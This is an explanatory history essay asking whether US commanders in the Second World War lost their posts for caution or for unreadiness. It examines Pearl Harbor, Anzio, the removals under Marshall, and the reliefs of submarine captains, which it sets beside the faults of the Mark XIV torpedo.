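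The joint congressional committee of 1945–46 replaced the word "dereliction" with "errors of judgment". Two of its senators filed minority views. Dorn's review in 1995 mostly agreed with the committee. He concluded that many people shared the responsibility, that relieving both commanders had still been right, and that there was no good reason to restore their higher ranks posthumously.

These findings differ on how much blame the two men deserved, but none includes a charge of reluctance to fight. King's phrase fits Kimmel, who failed to send out patrols, better than Short, whose error was partly one of action. Short took measures against the wrong danger, and by lining up his planes he made them easier to destroy.

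### Why the case still matters

Pearl Harbor shows that superiors can punish an omission quickly. A failure to prepare for an enemy attack is easier to see than a missed opportunity, because the attack has a known date, thousands of witnesses and a list of sunken ships. In this respect, the removals resemble the peacetime relief of a captain whose ship has run aground. Dorn made the same comparison, saying that the captain is accountable whether or not he was on the bridge.

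The lesson for other officers was also different from the lesson of McClellan's removal. An admiral who wanted to avoid Kimmel's fate would have kept more planes on patrol and more guns manned, at the expense of preparing to attack. Because that lesson encourages vigilance and could easily make a commander more defensive, it does not support the idea that war rewards boldness.

The result of the battle also mattered a great deal. The historian Robert Love, who opposed clearing Kimmel's name, argued in the same 1999 debate that Kimmel would have kept his command if the Americans had won. He was probably right, which means that an equally unprepared commander whom the Japanese didn't attack was unlikely to be removed.

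### Douglas MacArthur

MacArthur, who commanded the US Army in the Philippines, is the most awkward comparison. He received much the same warning as Short on 27 November, but unlike Short he replied that extended air reconnaissance was about to begin and that everything was ready for a successful defense. Japanese aircraft struck Clark Field, his main bomber base, about ten hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. He had known for most of that time that the country was at war, yet the raid caught his bombers on the ground and destroyed about half of the heavy ones. Historians still argue about whether he, his chief of staff or his air commander was most to blame. Roosevelt kept him in command, and the following spring MacArthur received a much larger command in the Southwest Pacific.

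There were practical reasons to treat MacArthur differently. Japan was invading the Philippines within days, and replacing him mid-campaign would have been risky, whereas Hawaii had a pause in which a new commander could take over. Stimson's argument about keeping the base's commanders out of an investigation did not apply, because nobody had ordered one in the Philippines. MacArthur also soon became a hero to the American public. But none of this means he was better prepared than Kimmel and Short, and if unreadiness alone had been the test, he should have been removed too.

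Raymond Spruance, a leading wartime admiral, thought the Army would have lost a very able man if it had treated MacArthur like Kimmel and Short. He believed the two were blamed so that Americans would not lose confidence in their government. Dorn gives a milder version of this motive, the need to restore confidence in the armed forces' leadership. The treatment of other officers supports this reading. Stark remained chief of naval operations until March 1942 and then received another four-star post, although the Navy court and King both thought he had failed to keep Kimmel informed. Marshall, who had missed Short's report, kept his job and soon began removing other generals.

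### William Pye and Wake Island

Vice Admiral William Pye, who took over the fleet until Nimitz could arrive, had predicted on 6 December that Japan would never attack the United States. He inherited Kimmel's operation to relieve the Marines on Wake Island, who had driven off one Japanese landing, and to trap the Japanese. Kimmel had planned to use all three of the Pacific's available aircraft carriers. The *Saratoga* would go to Wake while the *Lexington* raided the Marshalls and the *Enterprise* waited near Midway in support.

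On 21 December Wake reported attacks by carrier planes. Pye called off the operation soon afterwards, when the *Saratoga* was still about 600 miles away. The island fell on the 23rd. Officers on the carriers were furious, and some urged their admirals to ignore the order. Rear Admiral Aubrey Fitch went to his cabin to avoid hearing his staff's "mutinous" talk.

*H-002-2B* (Cox, 2016), a newsletter on US Navy history, gives Pye's reasons. The fleet's intelligence officer correctly judged that Japan had sent two carriers to Wake, but could not rule out more. With the battleships out of action, the three carriers were also Hawaii's main defense, and Pye felt some duty to hand them over to Nimitz intact. His fear of submarines was reasonable too, since in January one put the *Saratoga* out of action for months.

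Pye was far more cautious than Kimmel, so removing an unready commander immediately put a less aggressive one in charge. Pye's command was always temporary and ended on schedule when Nimitz arrived; he was not relieved for cause. He returned to two-star rank and became president of the Naval War College later in 1942. His decision may have hurt his chances of another major command, but the evidence is inconclusive.

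### Robert Ghormley and William Halsey

The removal of Vice Admiral Robert Ghormley on 18 October 1942 comes much closer to a removal for caution. Ghormley commanded the South Pacific, where American and Japanese forces had been fighting over Guadalcanal since August. Nimitz replaced him with William Halsey, who was known for aggression. The Navy did not explain the change, and within a week a press report, *Ghormley Replaced*, carried the subheading "Not aggressive enough?"

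The historian Richard Frank blames Ghormley for commanding passively, for keeping his staff in cramped quarters aboard an old transport, and above all for never visiting the front. Oliver (2020), in *Vice Admiral Robert L. Ghormley*, is more sympathetic. Ghormley had to set up a new headquarters with very little, and within a month he received orders to invade Guadalcanal. Oliver attributes most of the later disappointments to shortages, though he accepts that poor communications and Ghormley's absence from the front made matters worse.

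Ghormley's health is the main complication. He had severely abscessed teeth, and Nimitz explained in a 1961 letter to Ghormley's son that he had believed him to be "on the verge of a nervous breakdown". Nimitz may have been choosing the kindest reason available, but his explanation also fits what Ghormley's critics describe, because a sick and exhausted man is likely to stay at headquarters and do too little. Craig Symonds, a biographer of Nimitz, says in Audioboom's interview *The Aggressive Commander* that Nimitz relieved Ghormley because he thought him too cautious and in poor health.

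Halsey's availability probably affected the timing. He had been in the hospital before the Battle of Midway in June but was fit again by October. Ghormley was not entirely surprised to lose the command, but he was surprised to come home in November and find newspapers blaming him for the Navy's defeat off Savo Island in August. Before the war he had been on the Navy's short list of forty admirals likely to lead in wartime, which did not include Nimitz or Spruance. In London in 1940, he had handled delicate talks with the British well, without committing the United States to anything. His restraint served him well there, but Nimitz needed someone more aggressive on Guadalcanal.

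## How did Marshall's army decide which generals to remove?

George Marshall rarely chose which generals would lose their commands in combat. Usually a general's immediate superior made the decision, a more senior commander in the theater agreed, and Marshall approved it from Washington. Some of the generals removed in combat had certainly been too passive, but several had other failings, and at least one was among the most aggressive in the Army. The removals Marshall directed himself came mostly before the United States entered the war and were meant mainly to replace old officers with younger ones. Later accounts often merge these two kinds of removal into a single purge of slow and timid generals.

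### The clearing before the war

In October 1939, a month after becoming chief of staff, Marshall said that most of the Army's generals were "too old to command troops in battle" and too set in their ideas to change. Thomas Ricks describes the removals that followed in a HistoryNet article adapted from his 2012 book *The Generals*. In the summer and fall of 1941, the Army retired or discharged 195 regular officers, of whom 117 were lieutenant colonels and none ranked above colonel. Another 269 National Guard and Reserve officers had to leave. Marshall estimated that he forced out at least 600 officers before the country entered the war.

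Marshall also pushed dozens of generals into retirement, but the 600 were officers of all ranks. Defense Media Network's review of Ricks's book misreported the figure as about 600 generals, "including 16 Army division commanders". Those 16 lost their commands in combat, a separate process from the retirements. In CNAS's *General Failure* (2012), an essay on American generalship, Ricks counts 155 officers who commanded Army divisions in combat, so the 16 make up about 10 percent. At least five commanders of corps, which are made up of several divisions, also lost their posts.

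Marshall's main concern before the war was age. When service newspapers accused him of throwing out the brains of the Army, he said he was eliminating "considerable arteriosclerosis". He also removed one general for being slow. Brigadier General Charles Bundel told him that rewriting the Army's training manuals would take 18 months. Marshall offered three months, then four, and relieved Bundel when he still called it impossible. But Bundel lost his job over how fast his staff could write manuals, which has little to do with caution in battle.

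Carlson cites the historian Christopher Gabel, who thinks that Marshall had almost certainly chosen his most important commanders before the large maneuvers of 1941 and that the maneuvers mainly gave them practice. Only 11 of the 42 generals who commanded a division or larger force in the maneuvers went on to command in combat, but that doesn't necessarily mean the others had failed a test. Marshall would also have needed many new generals even if he had removed nobody, because the Army grew from fewer than 200,000 people when he took over to nearly seven million by the summer of 1943.

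### Pershing and Blois

Marshall had learned about removing officers from John Pershing, who commanded the American army in France in the First World War. Marshall served on Pershing's staff there and then spent five years as his aide. Pershing relieved at least six division commanders and two corps commanders. He often moved a general to a minor post first and sent him home soon afterward. Robert Bullard, one of his generals, wrote in his diary that Pershing wanted results and "will sacrifice any man who does not bring them".

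In March 1918 Pershing set up boards at Blois, France, to deal with officers whose commanders considered them unfit. Faulkner (2024) writes in *Morals and the AEF Officer Corps* that roughly 1,870 officers went before these boards, including a dozen generals. This was a little over 2 percent of Pershing's 82,000 officers. Soldiers called being sent to Blois getting "blooeyed", and according to Carlson, Marshall believed that the fear of it made officers carry out their orders with more determination.

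The files from Blois suggest that the Army could send an officer there for almost any reason. One captain had lent his soldiers money at extortionate rates, a lieutenant had bought 32 pounds of chewing tobacco to resell to his men, and another lieutenant had caught a venereal disease. The boards treated men who broke down under fire more gently. Second Lieutenant Morris Oppenheim had fought well in the summer of 1918, but he left his unit during an attack that October, and military police found him in Paris a week later. The Army could have tried him for desertion, but the board agreed with his commander that he should have a job away from the fighting.

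Pershing also removed officers because they would not fight, and these were the removals that impressed Marshall. But officers could be sent to Blois for so many different offenses that their fear of it must have been a rather general fear of displeasing their commanders.

### How a removal worked

The 90th Infantry Division in Normandy shows the procedure at every level. It went into action under Brigadier General Jay MacKelvie a few days after the June 1944 landings. On 12 June the assistant commander, Sam Williams, found MacKelvie sheltering in a ditch beside a hedgerow and shouted at him to get out and lead. The next day Lawton Collins, the corps commander, walked through the division's area and found no headquarters and no fighting. He removed MacKelvie that day and told the new commander, Eugene Landrum, to dismiss two of the three regimental commanders.

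Landrum then clashed with Williams and asked to replace him with a general of "a more optimistic and calming attitude". Omar Bradley, the senior American general in France, agreed and demoted Williams to colonel. A few weeks later Bradley removed Landrum too. Bradley had already brought Raymond McLain from Italy to England so that he could replace a division commander when needed. Two days after taking over from Landrum, McLain gave Bradley a list of 16 more officers he wanted removed.

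Williams had confronted MacKelvie about his passivity, yet he lost his own post because he got along badly with MacKelvie's successor. Marshall's standards help explain this. In 1920 he had listed energy, loyalty and optimism among the qualities of a successful leader, and he wanted pessimists removed quickly because he thought their pessimism spread to their units. A pessimistic general therefore risked removal even if he was brave and active.

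Ricks says that generals typically had a few months to succeed. In a 2014 lecture, he put the limit at "90 days to get it right, get killed or get removed" (reported in DiCicco, 2014, *MCU speaker criticizes lack of accountability in Army brass*). No rule set this limit, and MacKelvie had only a few days. Carlson calls the system an improvised process, in which Marshall and Eisenhower judged each case separately.

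The Army's system of temporary ranks made removal easier. Most wartime generals held that rank only for the duration of the war and had a much lower permanent rank they could return to. Eisenhower told Marshall that the Army had given these officers wartime rank for wartime jobs and could take it away if they fell short.

Removal did not always end a career. At least five generals who lost a combat command later received another division: Orlando Ward, Terry Allen, Leroy Watson, Albert Brown and Frederick Irving. Watson was first demoted to colonel and had to work his way back up. If all five were among Ricks's 16 removed division commanders, almost a third got a second chance. Armed Forces Journal's *Command and Accountability* stresses that most of the removed division commanders never returned to command.

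Bradley thought the 90th Division became one of the best in Europe, and the retired colonel Henry Gole credits the policy of quick removal. He may be right, but the division had also lost all its original infantrymen within six weeks, and the junior officers who survived had learned their trade and risen to command battalions. We cannot tell from one division's recovery how much of the improvement came from removing generals.

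### How many lacked drive?

Ricks's total of 21 or more removals does not show how many were for caution. The U.S. Army Military History Institute's *Relief from Command* (2011), a guide for researchers, lists many of the removed generals but seldom gives the reasons. The table sorts fourteen of the better-known cases by the main complaint against each general.

| General | Command | Main complaint | Closest reason |
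|---|---|---|---|
| John Lucas | VI Corps, Anzio, 1944 | Did not push inland | Failure to act |
| Jay MacKelvie | 90th Division, Normandy, 1944 | Sheltered while his division stood still | Failure to act |
| Ernest Dawley | VI Corps, Salerno, 1943 | Nervous and indecisive in battle | Mostly failure to act |
| Edwin Harding | 32nd Division, New Guinea, 1942 | Attack stalled | Failure to act, disputed |
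| Orlando Ward | 1st Armored Division, Tunisia, 1943 | Attack stalled | Failure to act, disputed |
| Albert Brown | 7th Division, Attu, 1943 | Attack stalled | Failure to act, disputed |
| Ralph Smith | 27th Division, Saipan, 1944 | Fell behind neighboring divisions | Failure to act, disputed |
| William McMahon | 8th Division, Normandy, 1944 | Attack stalled | Failure to act, disputed |
| Lloyd Fredendall | II Corps, Tunisia, 1943 | Lost control of his corps | Mixed |
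| Eugene Landrum | 90th Division, Normandy, 1944 | Poor results | Unclear |
| Leroy Watson | 3rd Armored Division, Normandy, 1944 | Poor results | Unclear |
| Alan Jones | 106th Division, Ardennes, 1944 | German attack overran much of his division | Unreadiness or health |
| Terry Allen | 1st Division, Sicily, 1943 | Poor discipline, tiredness | Other |
| John Wood | 4th Armored Division, France, 1944 | Quarrels over how to use tanks | Other |

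Three of the fourteen lost their commands mainly for lack of drive, and five more may have. Those five are hard to judge because a stalled attack looks much the same from headquarters whether the general is timid or the task is impossible. On Saipan, the Marine general Holland Smith removed Ralph Smith because Ralph Smith's Army division had fallen behind the Marines on either side. An Army board later found that Holland Smith had the authority to remove him but that the facts did not justify it.

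Allen did not lack drive. Holden quotes Harold Alexander, the senior British commander in the Mediterranean, as calling Allen the best division leader he had seen in either world war.

None of the fourteen lost his command for being too bold. In the Civil War, by contrast, Pope and Burnside both lost theirs after failed attacks. The sample is small and includes mainly famous cases, but if the other removals were similar, an American division commander in the Second World War was more likely to be removed for attacking slowly than for taking heavy casualties.

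### Fredendall and Dawley

Lloyd Fredendall commanded the American corps that the Germans beat at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in February 1943. The corps suffered about 6,000 casualties among some 30,000 men. Fredendall had put his headquarters in a canyon nearly seventy miles behind the front, where two hundred engineers dug shelters for it. Before the battle, Eisenhower wrote to him, warning against generals who stayed too close to their command posts. During the fighting, Fredendall handed the battle over to Ernest Harmon, a general who had just arrived to assist him, and went to bed for most of a day.

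Fredendall's fellow generals called him a coward, but his failings went well beyond caution. He quarreled with his British allies and his own division commanders, and he sent orders in a private code that baffled their recipients. Eisenhower's main complaint to Marshall was that Fredendall could not build a team. He also noticed a "peculiar apathy" about the next attack, which is closer to a charge of passivity. At least five senior officers, including Alexander, pressed Eisenhower to act before he removed Fredendall in March. Eisenhower was also partly to blame for Kasserine, because he had chosen to hold a forward line that was harder to defend.

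Eisenhower removed corps commander Ernest Dawley after the landings at Salerno. Dawley seems to have struggled with the strain of battle, and such a general would probably be as bad at stopping an attack as at launching one. John Lucas took over the corps and lost the command five months later.

### John Lucas at Anzio

In the winter of 1943–44, German defenses in the mountains stopped the Allied armies well south of Rome. The Allies decided to land Lucas's VI Corps behind those defenses, at the port of Anzio, to threaten the German supply roads. The ground inland from Anzio is flat as far as the Alban Hills, which overlook the beaches and the routes to Rome. Before the landing, Lucas noted that the hills were more than twenty miles away and that he could find no other ground where he could stop a determined attack.

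Under an early version of the plan, Lucas was to secure a beachhead and then "advance and secure" the hills. In the final order, issued on 12 January, his superior, Mark Clark, told him only to "advance on" them. The historian Martin Blumenson thinks Clark was deliberately vague so that Lucas could respond to what the Germans did instead of having to follow a fixed plan. The wording also let Lucas stop short of the hills without disobeying.

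The corps landed on 22 January 1944 and took the Germans completely by surprise, capturing more than two hundred soldiers, many still in bed. Within hours, Albert Kesselring, the German commander in Italy, ordered parts of eleven divisions toward the hills. Clark visited soon after the landing and told Lucas as he left, "don't stick your neck out, Johnny", adding that he had done so at Salerno and regretted it. Lucas, who wrote in his diary, "I will not be stampeded," spent the next week landing troops and supplies and strengthening the beachhead.

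Lucas launched his main attack on 30 January, when he had the equivalent of four divisions. He aimed at Campoleone and Cisterna, two road and rail junctions between the beachhead and the hills. He had delayed the attack by a day so that newly arrived units could prepare. His intelligence staff expected hastily built defenses and an enemy who would fall back under pressure. Instead the attackers ran into a German division they had not known was there. Two Ranger battalions, 767 men in all, crept toward Cisterna during the night, and only six men returned.

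Clark wrote in his diary that day that Lucas should have sent tanks toward the two towns more aggressively, although he doubted the corps could have held the hills. Alexander, Clark's superior, had complimented Lucas on the landing as late as 25 January. When Alexander returned on 1 February, he was visibly less pleased, and Lucas predicted in his diary that his own head would "fall in the basket". By mid-February Alexander was writing to London that the corps headquarters lacked drive. Eisenhower offered to lend George Patton for a month.

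A large German counterattack began on 16 February, and Lucas's corps stopped it within a few days. On the 20th Clark told Lucas to keep up the good work, even though Clark and Alexander had already decided to replace him. Alexander later recalled warning Clark that if the Germans drove the corps into the sea, Clark would lose his command too. On the evening of the 22nd, a month after the landing, Clark relieved Lucas and gave the corps to Lucian Truscott, who had asked Clark to leave Lucas in charge. Lucas wrote that he had thought he was "winning something of a victory."

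The case against Lucas relies heavily on what the Germans said afterwards. Kesselring's chief of staff, Siegfried Westphal, wrote that the road to Rome was open and that nobody could have stopped a bold advance guard from entering the city, but the advance guard might not have been able to hold it.

The farther Lucas advanced inland, the longer the front he would have had to hold. If a beachhead is a semicircle around a port, its front is about 3.14 times its depth, or about 31 miles at a depth of ten miles and 63 miles at twenty. At twenty miles, the two divisions that landed first would each have had to hold more than 30 miles. Lucas could have sent out a narrow column instead, but the Germans could have cut the road behind it. Ships supplied his corps, while Kesselring had railroads. Several historians, including Steven Ossad and Douglas Porch, think Clark and Alexander made Lucas a scapegoat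 for a bad plan. Carlson also thinks the plan was flawed from the beginning, but he considers the removal justified.

The argument that the Germans would have destroyed an early advance is convincing for an advance on Rome and probably for one to the hills. It is weaker for Campoleone and Cisterna, which were much closer. The Germans had no organized line for about two days after the landing, and Lucas might have taken both towns at modest risk. Clark made roughly this complaint in his diary, but he wrote it on the day the attack failed, and a few days earlier he had himself advised taking no chances.

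Some doubts about Lucas predated the outcome. Patton visited him a few weeks before the landing and wondered in his diary whether Lucas had "sufficient drive". Lucas also had little faith in the operation and commanded it largely from a cellar near the harbor. His superiors removed him mainly for failing to act, and secondarily for the exhaustion that Clark and others noticed. But Lincoln had ordered McClellan to advance and waited weeks for him to obey. Lucas's superiors gave him an ambiguous order, praised him for the first few days, and only then decided that he should have moved.

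### Did quick removal encourage boldness?

Ricks argues that Marshall's readiness to remove generals encouraged "prudent risk taking". He quotes Wade Markel, a retired officer and personnel specialist, who says a wartime commander faced unlimited advancement for success or summary dismissal for failure. Removing weak commanders makes room for better ones, as when Truscott replaced Lucas, and it may change how the remaining commanders behave. Ricks's examples mostly support the first effect. The second is harder to see in individual cases, because officers seldom write down that they attacked to keep their jobs.

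Giving removed officers another command ought to matter a great deal for the second effect. In the earlier example, an officer gained 1 point for a success, lost 10 for a failed attack and lost 5 for waiting, so attacking made sense above a 45 percent chance of success. If the hope of another command reduces the loss from a failed attack to 7, the threshold drops to 25 percent. But if it also reduces the loss from waiting to 3.5, the threshold rises back to about 44 percent. Second chances therefore encourage boldness only if they go mainly to officers who tried something and failed. Marshall's army gave them to Allen, whom nobody thought timid, but also to Ward and Brown, whose attacks had stalled.

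Carlson mainly objects that Marshall and Eisenhower often promoted and protected people they knew. Fredendall and Lucas lost their corps, while Clark, Bradley and Courtney Hodges kept larger commands after failures that Carlson considers at least as serious. In 1942 Marshall sent Eisenhower a list of nine candidates to lead the landing at Oran in Algeria, including Clark, Dawley, Lucas and Fredendall. In 1943 Marshall sent Lucas to the Mediterranean as an observer and promised to look after him if the generals there sent him home for being too critical. Marshall may simply have been backing officers he had good reason to trust, but commanders who knew about such ties could reasonably think that friendship mattered as well as results.

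James Gavin, who led an airborne division in Europe, thought the Army removed too many people. He complained that Eisenhower eventually ran out of good commanders, and that dismissing a general whose untrained division did badly in its first battle was wasteful. Gavin was willing to remove officers himself, and on 7 June 1944 he relieved a battalion commander who responded to an order to attack by saying he did not feel well. Blumenson went further and wrote in 1971 that most of the war's reliefs were unwarranted. Ricks answers both men in a book chapter that appears online as Weapons and Warfare's *The Marshall system and the new model American general*. He says that they overlook the cost of keeping a failing commander, and that removals opened the way for younger officers like Gavin. This is a fair reply to Blumenson, but it does not really address Gavin's point about first battles, when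 a superior has the least evidence about a general and no tested replacement.

Ricks's reviewers were not convinced that the removals won battles. The Claremont Review of Books objected that he gave no statistics linking them to success, and that the Army followed the system he described too inconsistently for it to count as one. A reviewer who had written the Army's official history of the 1991 Gulf War argued in *Quality Command* that giving a failing general another chance can work just as well. Ulysses Grant did badly at Shiloh, but he was far enough from the eastern newspapers to have time to improve, and he later led the Union to victory. Guillot's review of *The Generals* is much more favorable, but he suspects that Marshall could remove people because he had more capable replacements available than later chiefs of staff did.

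Another criticism, which Ricks takes seriously, is that the system produced conformists. Marshall distrusted eccentrics and wanted cheerful team players. Ricks's model of such a general is William Simpson, who commanded an army so smoothly that hardly anyone remembers him. The historian Russell Weigley found "unimaginative caution" among American generals in Europe and thought bolder ones might have shortened the war. Harmon described Hodges's First Army, where many of the removals took place, as "slow, cautious and without much zip". If the threat of removal reliably made commanders bold, that army should have been one of the boldest.

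Caution may have suited an army with so many advantages. Bradley had about twenty tanks for every German one, and a general who expects to win eventually has less reason to gamble. Carlson also finds that the division and corps commanders were often more daring than the generals above them. Ricks's theory would predict this, since those higher commanders almost never lost their posts, but they may also have been cautious because they had more men to lose and allies to keep happy.

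## How many American submarine captains lost command for lack of aggression?

In the first year of the war against Japan, the US Navy relieved about one submarine captain in nine for poor patrols, and some of those captains were probably unlucky rather than timid. Popular accounts give a much higher figure. Military History Online's *Fizzling Fish and Hidebound Bureucrats*, for example, says that thirty percent of captains were removed in 1942 as "unfit for duty" and replaced by more spirited men. If that were right, submarines would provide some of the best evidence that cautious commanders lose their commands in wartime, because a submarine captain usually operated alone, far from his superiors, and decided for himself whether to attack.

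### Counting the removals

The high figure comes from Clay Blair's *Silent Victory* (1975), the best-known history of the campaign. Blair wrote that the three Pacific submarine commands relieved about 40 of 135 captains in 1942, almost 30 percent, "because of poor health, battle fatigue, or nonproductivity, mostly the last". Nonproductivity meant not sinking ships. Even in Blair's account, some of the 40 were ill or exhausted, but people who repeat the number usually leave that out.

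In *The First Skipper Problem*, an article submitted to the Naval Submarine League in 2018, Captain Michael Junge checked Blair's count against patrol records and lists of commanding officers. He could confirm only 29 reliefs for cause among 131 captains. Ten of the 29 had physical or mental health problems, and some of them had asked to be relieved. Three reportedly lost command through bad planning or bad luck, and the records give no reason for two. Superiors removed the remaining 14 for poor patrols.

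| Captains who lost command | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All reliefs in 1942, according to Blair | about 40 of 135 | 30% |
| Reliefs for cause in the first year, according to Junge | 29 of 131 | 22% |
| Reliefs for poor patrols in the first year, according to Junge | 14 of 131 | 11% |
| Reliefs for any cause in the whole war, according to Junge | 60 of more than 700 | under 9% |

The risk was greatest at the start of the war. In the Pacific Fleet, 18 captains lost command in 1943 and eight in 1944. If poor patrols caused the same share of all 60 reliefs as of the first 29, about 4 percent of the war's submarine captains lost command because of them. The Army removed a larger share of its division commanders in combat, a tenth, but that figure covers removals for any reason.

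Captains cannot have lost command just for coming home without a sinking. American submarines made almost 200 patrols in the first thirteen months, and 76 ended without an attack. Only 64 ended with a sinking that postwar records confirm. Roughly 130 patrols therefore sank nothing, about as many as there were captains. Superiors believed there were more sinkings at the time, because some captains claimed too many, but they must still have forgiven many empty patrols. In the Atlantic, only five of 114 patrols sank anything, and Junge found no captain there who lost command for poor results, presumably because there were few targets and superiors allowed for it.

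### What became of them

Five of the 14 commanded submarines again later in the war. Of all 60 relieved captains, 25 received another command, in a submarine or a surface ship, and eight became executive officers (second in command of a vessel). Only two left the Navy, both because of severe mental illness.

Donald McGregor was one of those who got a second submarine. He won the Navy Cross for his first patrol in the *Gar*, then made two patrols in a row without attacking anything and lost command of her in November 1942. Within months he was given the *Seahorse*. After one patrol, his executive officer, Slade Cutter, complained that he was "failing in his duty", and McGregor lost that command as well. He went on to command a transport and retired as a rear admiral. Cutter took over the *Seahorse* and became one of the war's top submarine captains, according to Holwitt's *Execute Against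 Japan* (2009). McGregor's second removal makes it harder to blame the first on bad luck, and Cutter's success suggests that the boat was not the problem.

Sinking ships did not always protect a captain either. John McKnight of the *Porpoise* sank two on his last two patrols. Blair counted 23 good targets that McKnight had found, and Charles Lockwood, the admiral over him, regretted that he had not attacked more of them. McKnight then left submarines for communications duty. Superiors could make this kind of complaint because patrol reports listed the enemy ships a crew had sighted, with the range and what the captain did about each one, a record of missed opportunities that does not exist in peacetime.

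The Navy was fairly forgiving of captains who ran their submarines aground, a classic error of action. Junge names five who did so during the war. Three kept their boats or received others. One of the three, Francis Brown, damaged the *S-39* so badly that the crew abandoned her, but he got another submarine despite recommendations for a court-martial. The Navy removed the remaining two captains, but gave one a new submarine within weeks and the other a destroyer later. This is roughly what the theory of wartime boldness predicts, although a shortage of experienced captains would have had the same effect.

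### Torpedoes that did not work

Many captains attacked but sank nothing because their torpedoes failed. The Mark XIV, the standard submarine torpedo, had three faults. According to HistoryNet, the Navy found them one at a time because correcting each exposed the next.

The Mark XIV torpedo ran too deep and often passed under its target. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for it, had tested it with a practice head lighter than the real warhead. The bureau's depth recorder also happened to be wrong by the same amount as the torpedo's own depth control, so the tests didn't reveal either error. In February 1942 the bureau blamed inexperienced crews. Lockwood, who then commanded submarines in Australia, bought 500 feet of fishing net and had a submarine shoot at it. A torpedo set for ten feet cut the net at 25. The bureau called his tests flawed, ran its own, and admitted on 1 August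 that the torpedo ran 10 to 12 feet too deep.

Torpedoes at the right depth then began exploding early or not at all. They carried a secret magnetic exploder, which was supposed to sense a ship's magnetic field and detonate the torpedo beneath the hull. That field varies with the ship's location, and the bureau had tested the device off New England, far from the southern Pacific. Holwitt (2013), in *Unrestricted Submarine Victory*, adds that the bureau never tested it with a live warhead. In the summer of 1943, Lockwood finally told his captains to switch it off.

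On 24 July 1943, L. R. Daspit of the *Tinosa* attacked a 19,000-ton Japanese tanker. Two torpedoes that struck at an awkward angle exploded and stopped the ship. Daspit then moved to a perfect position and fired nine more, one after another, but none exploded. He took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor for inspection. Lockwood's staff then dropped test warheads from a crane onto steel plates and found that a square hit crushed the guides of the firing pin. Square hits failed seven times in ten, hits at 45 degrees failed half as often, and glancing hits always worked. So a captain who followed his training exactly had the worst chance of an explosion. Two square hits would both fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Captains could not rely on their torpedoes until October 1943.

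A superior who blamed a captain for his misses in 1942 could therefore easily have been blaming him for his torpedoes. Comparisons between captains were somewhat fairer because they all had the same torpedoes, but each patrol included only a few attacks, so luck mattered a great deal. The torpedoes are a much weaker excuse for the 76 patrols without any attack. At most, a captain who had seen good shots fail might have become less willing to reveal his position by firing again.

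### Captains who did as they were told

The Navy had also trained its captains to be careful. Its 1939 doctrine made enemy warships, especially the largest, the main targets and sharply limited attacks on merchant shipping. Hours after the raid on Pearl Harbor, captains received orders to sink every Japanese ship they could find. Benere (1992), in *A Critical Examination of the U.S. Navy's Use of Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, explains that attacking fast, well-guarded warships required extreme caution, and that captains stayed just as cautious when attacking merchant ships, where it did not help. The doctrine also favored attacking from deep underwater by sound alone. Of 4,873 wartime attacks that analysts later studied, captains made only 31 this way, and all 31 failed.

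Thomas Withers, who took over the Pacific Fleet's submarines in January 1941, described his preparations in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. He suspended the peacetime rules for torpedo practice and told his officers that the fighting power of their ships came before the lives of their crews. Some of his captains doubted that aircraft could hurt them, so he taught them to respect aircraft by having planes drop small firecracker bombs on any submarine their crews could see under water. When the war began, he met each captain before a patrol, urged him to be aggressive and warned him not to be rash. Withers considered it very important to avoid heavy losses early on, so he told captains not to hesitate to come home with any damage, and a captain who turned back with a leak in early 1942 was following those instructions.

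A submarine's results depended heavily on where it was sent, which the captain did not choose. According to Benere, only 15 percent of the patrols in 1942 went to the waters around Japan and Formosa and to the East China Sea, yet they accounted for 45 percent of the sinkings. The average patrol there sank four to five times as many ships as the average patrol elsewhere. Many of the other patrols went to strongly defended bases such as Truk. In the paragraph after his famous count of relieved captains, Blair wrote that the admirals who chose where to send submarines were the main reason for the poor results of 1942.

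### Kennedy and Morton

Marvin Kennedy of the *Wahoo* is one of the clearest cases of a commander losing his post for failing to act. On his first patrol, near Truk in September 1942, he fired at a lone freighter and missed, then crept away underwater for fear of aircraft, which one of his crew called demoralizing. A month later he let an aircraft carrier get away, and he later admitted that his approach had lacked aggressiveness and skill. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Wahoo I (SS-238)* gives these details and describes the decisive episode of his second patrol. On 10 December Kennedy found three loaded cargo ships escorted by one destroyer. He sank the largest cargo ship, and the destroyer dropped about forty depth charges. Two of his officers, Dudley Morton and Richard O'Kane, urged him to use the new radar and attack again, but he let the rest of the convoy go.

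Morton had sailed on that patrol as a prospective captain. *The Bravest Man*, a book about O'Kane, says that O'Kane and Morton both thought Kennedy far too cautious and that their superiors in Brisbane agreed. On 31 December Morton took over the *Wahoo*.

Kennedy nevertheless received the Silver Star for the same patrol. The citation, reproduced by Military Times, praises his "bold, aggressive tactics" and credits him with sinking a freighter and a Japanese submarine, though postwar records do not confirm that he sank the submarine. He later won a second Silver Star in command of a destroyer. Junge thinks such decorations are a reason to doubt the charge of timidity, and notes that four captains received the Navy Cross for patrols that supposedly cost them their commands. But Withers admitted that some early Navy Crosses were given for performances below the later standard, because medals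 were good for morale. In Kennedy's case, the judgment of officers who watched him refuse a second attack is better evidence than the citation.

Morton had himself lost command of the *Dolphin* earlier in 1942. His division commander called the submarine "filthy" and Morton incompetent to fix it. Morton considered the boat a death trap and was trying to get off it. He was about to leave submarines altogether when Captain John Brown, who had also played football at the Naval Academy, intervened. Holwitt reports that Brown could explain his choice only by Morton's football record and "the way Morton shakes hands". On his first patrol in command of the *Wahoo*, Morton entered a Japanese harbor using a chart improvised from a school atlas. Two days later he attacked a convoy and sank three ships. By the postwar count, he sank 19 ships in ten months.

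In August 1943 even Morton came back from the Sea of Japan without sinking a ship by torpedo. His report, *U.S.S. Wahoo, Report of War Patrol Number Six* (1943), describes nine attacks with ten torpedoes, including one hit that did not explode. In it he remarks, "Damn the torpedoes." By results alone this was a worse patrol than Kennedy's last. But Lockwood had seen what Morton could do and let him go straight back to the same waters. The *Wahoo* did not return, and everyone aboard died.

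### What the recount leaves open

Junge could not find about 11 of Blair's 40 captains. Blair interviewed hundreds of submariners, so he may have known of quiet transfers that the records do not list as reliefs for cause. If all 11 lost command for poor patrols, the total rises to 25 of 135, or 19 percent. Adding the ten health cases and the two unexplained ones brings it to 27 percent, close to Blair's figure, but only if every doubtful case was a removal for poor patrols.

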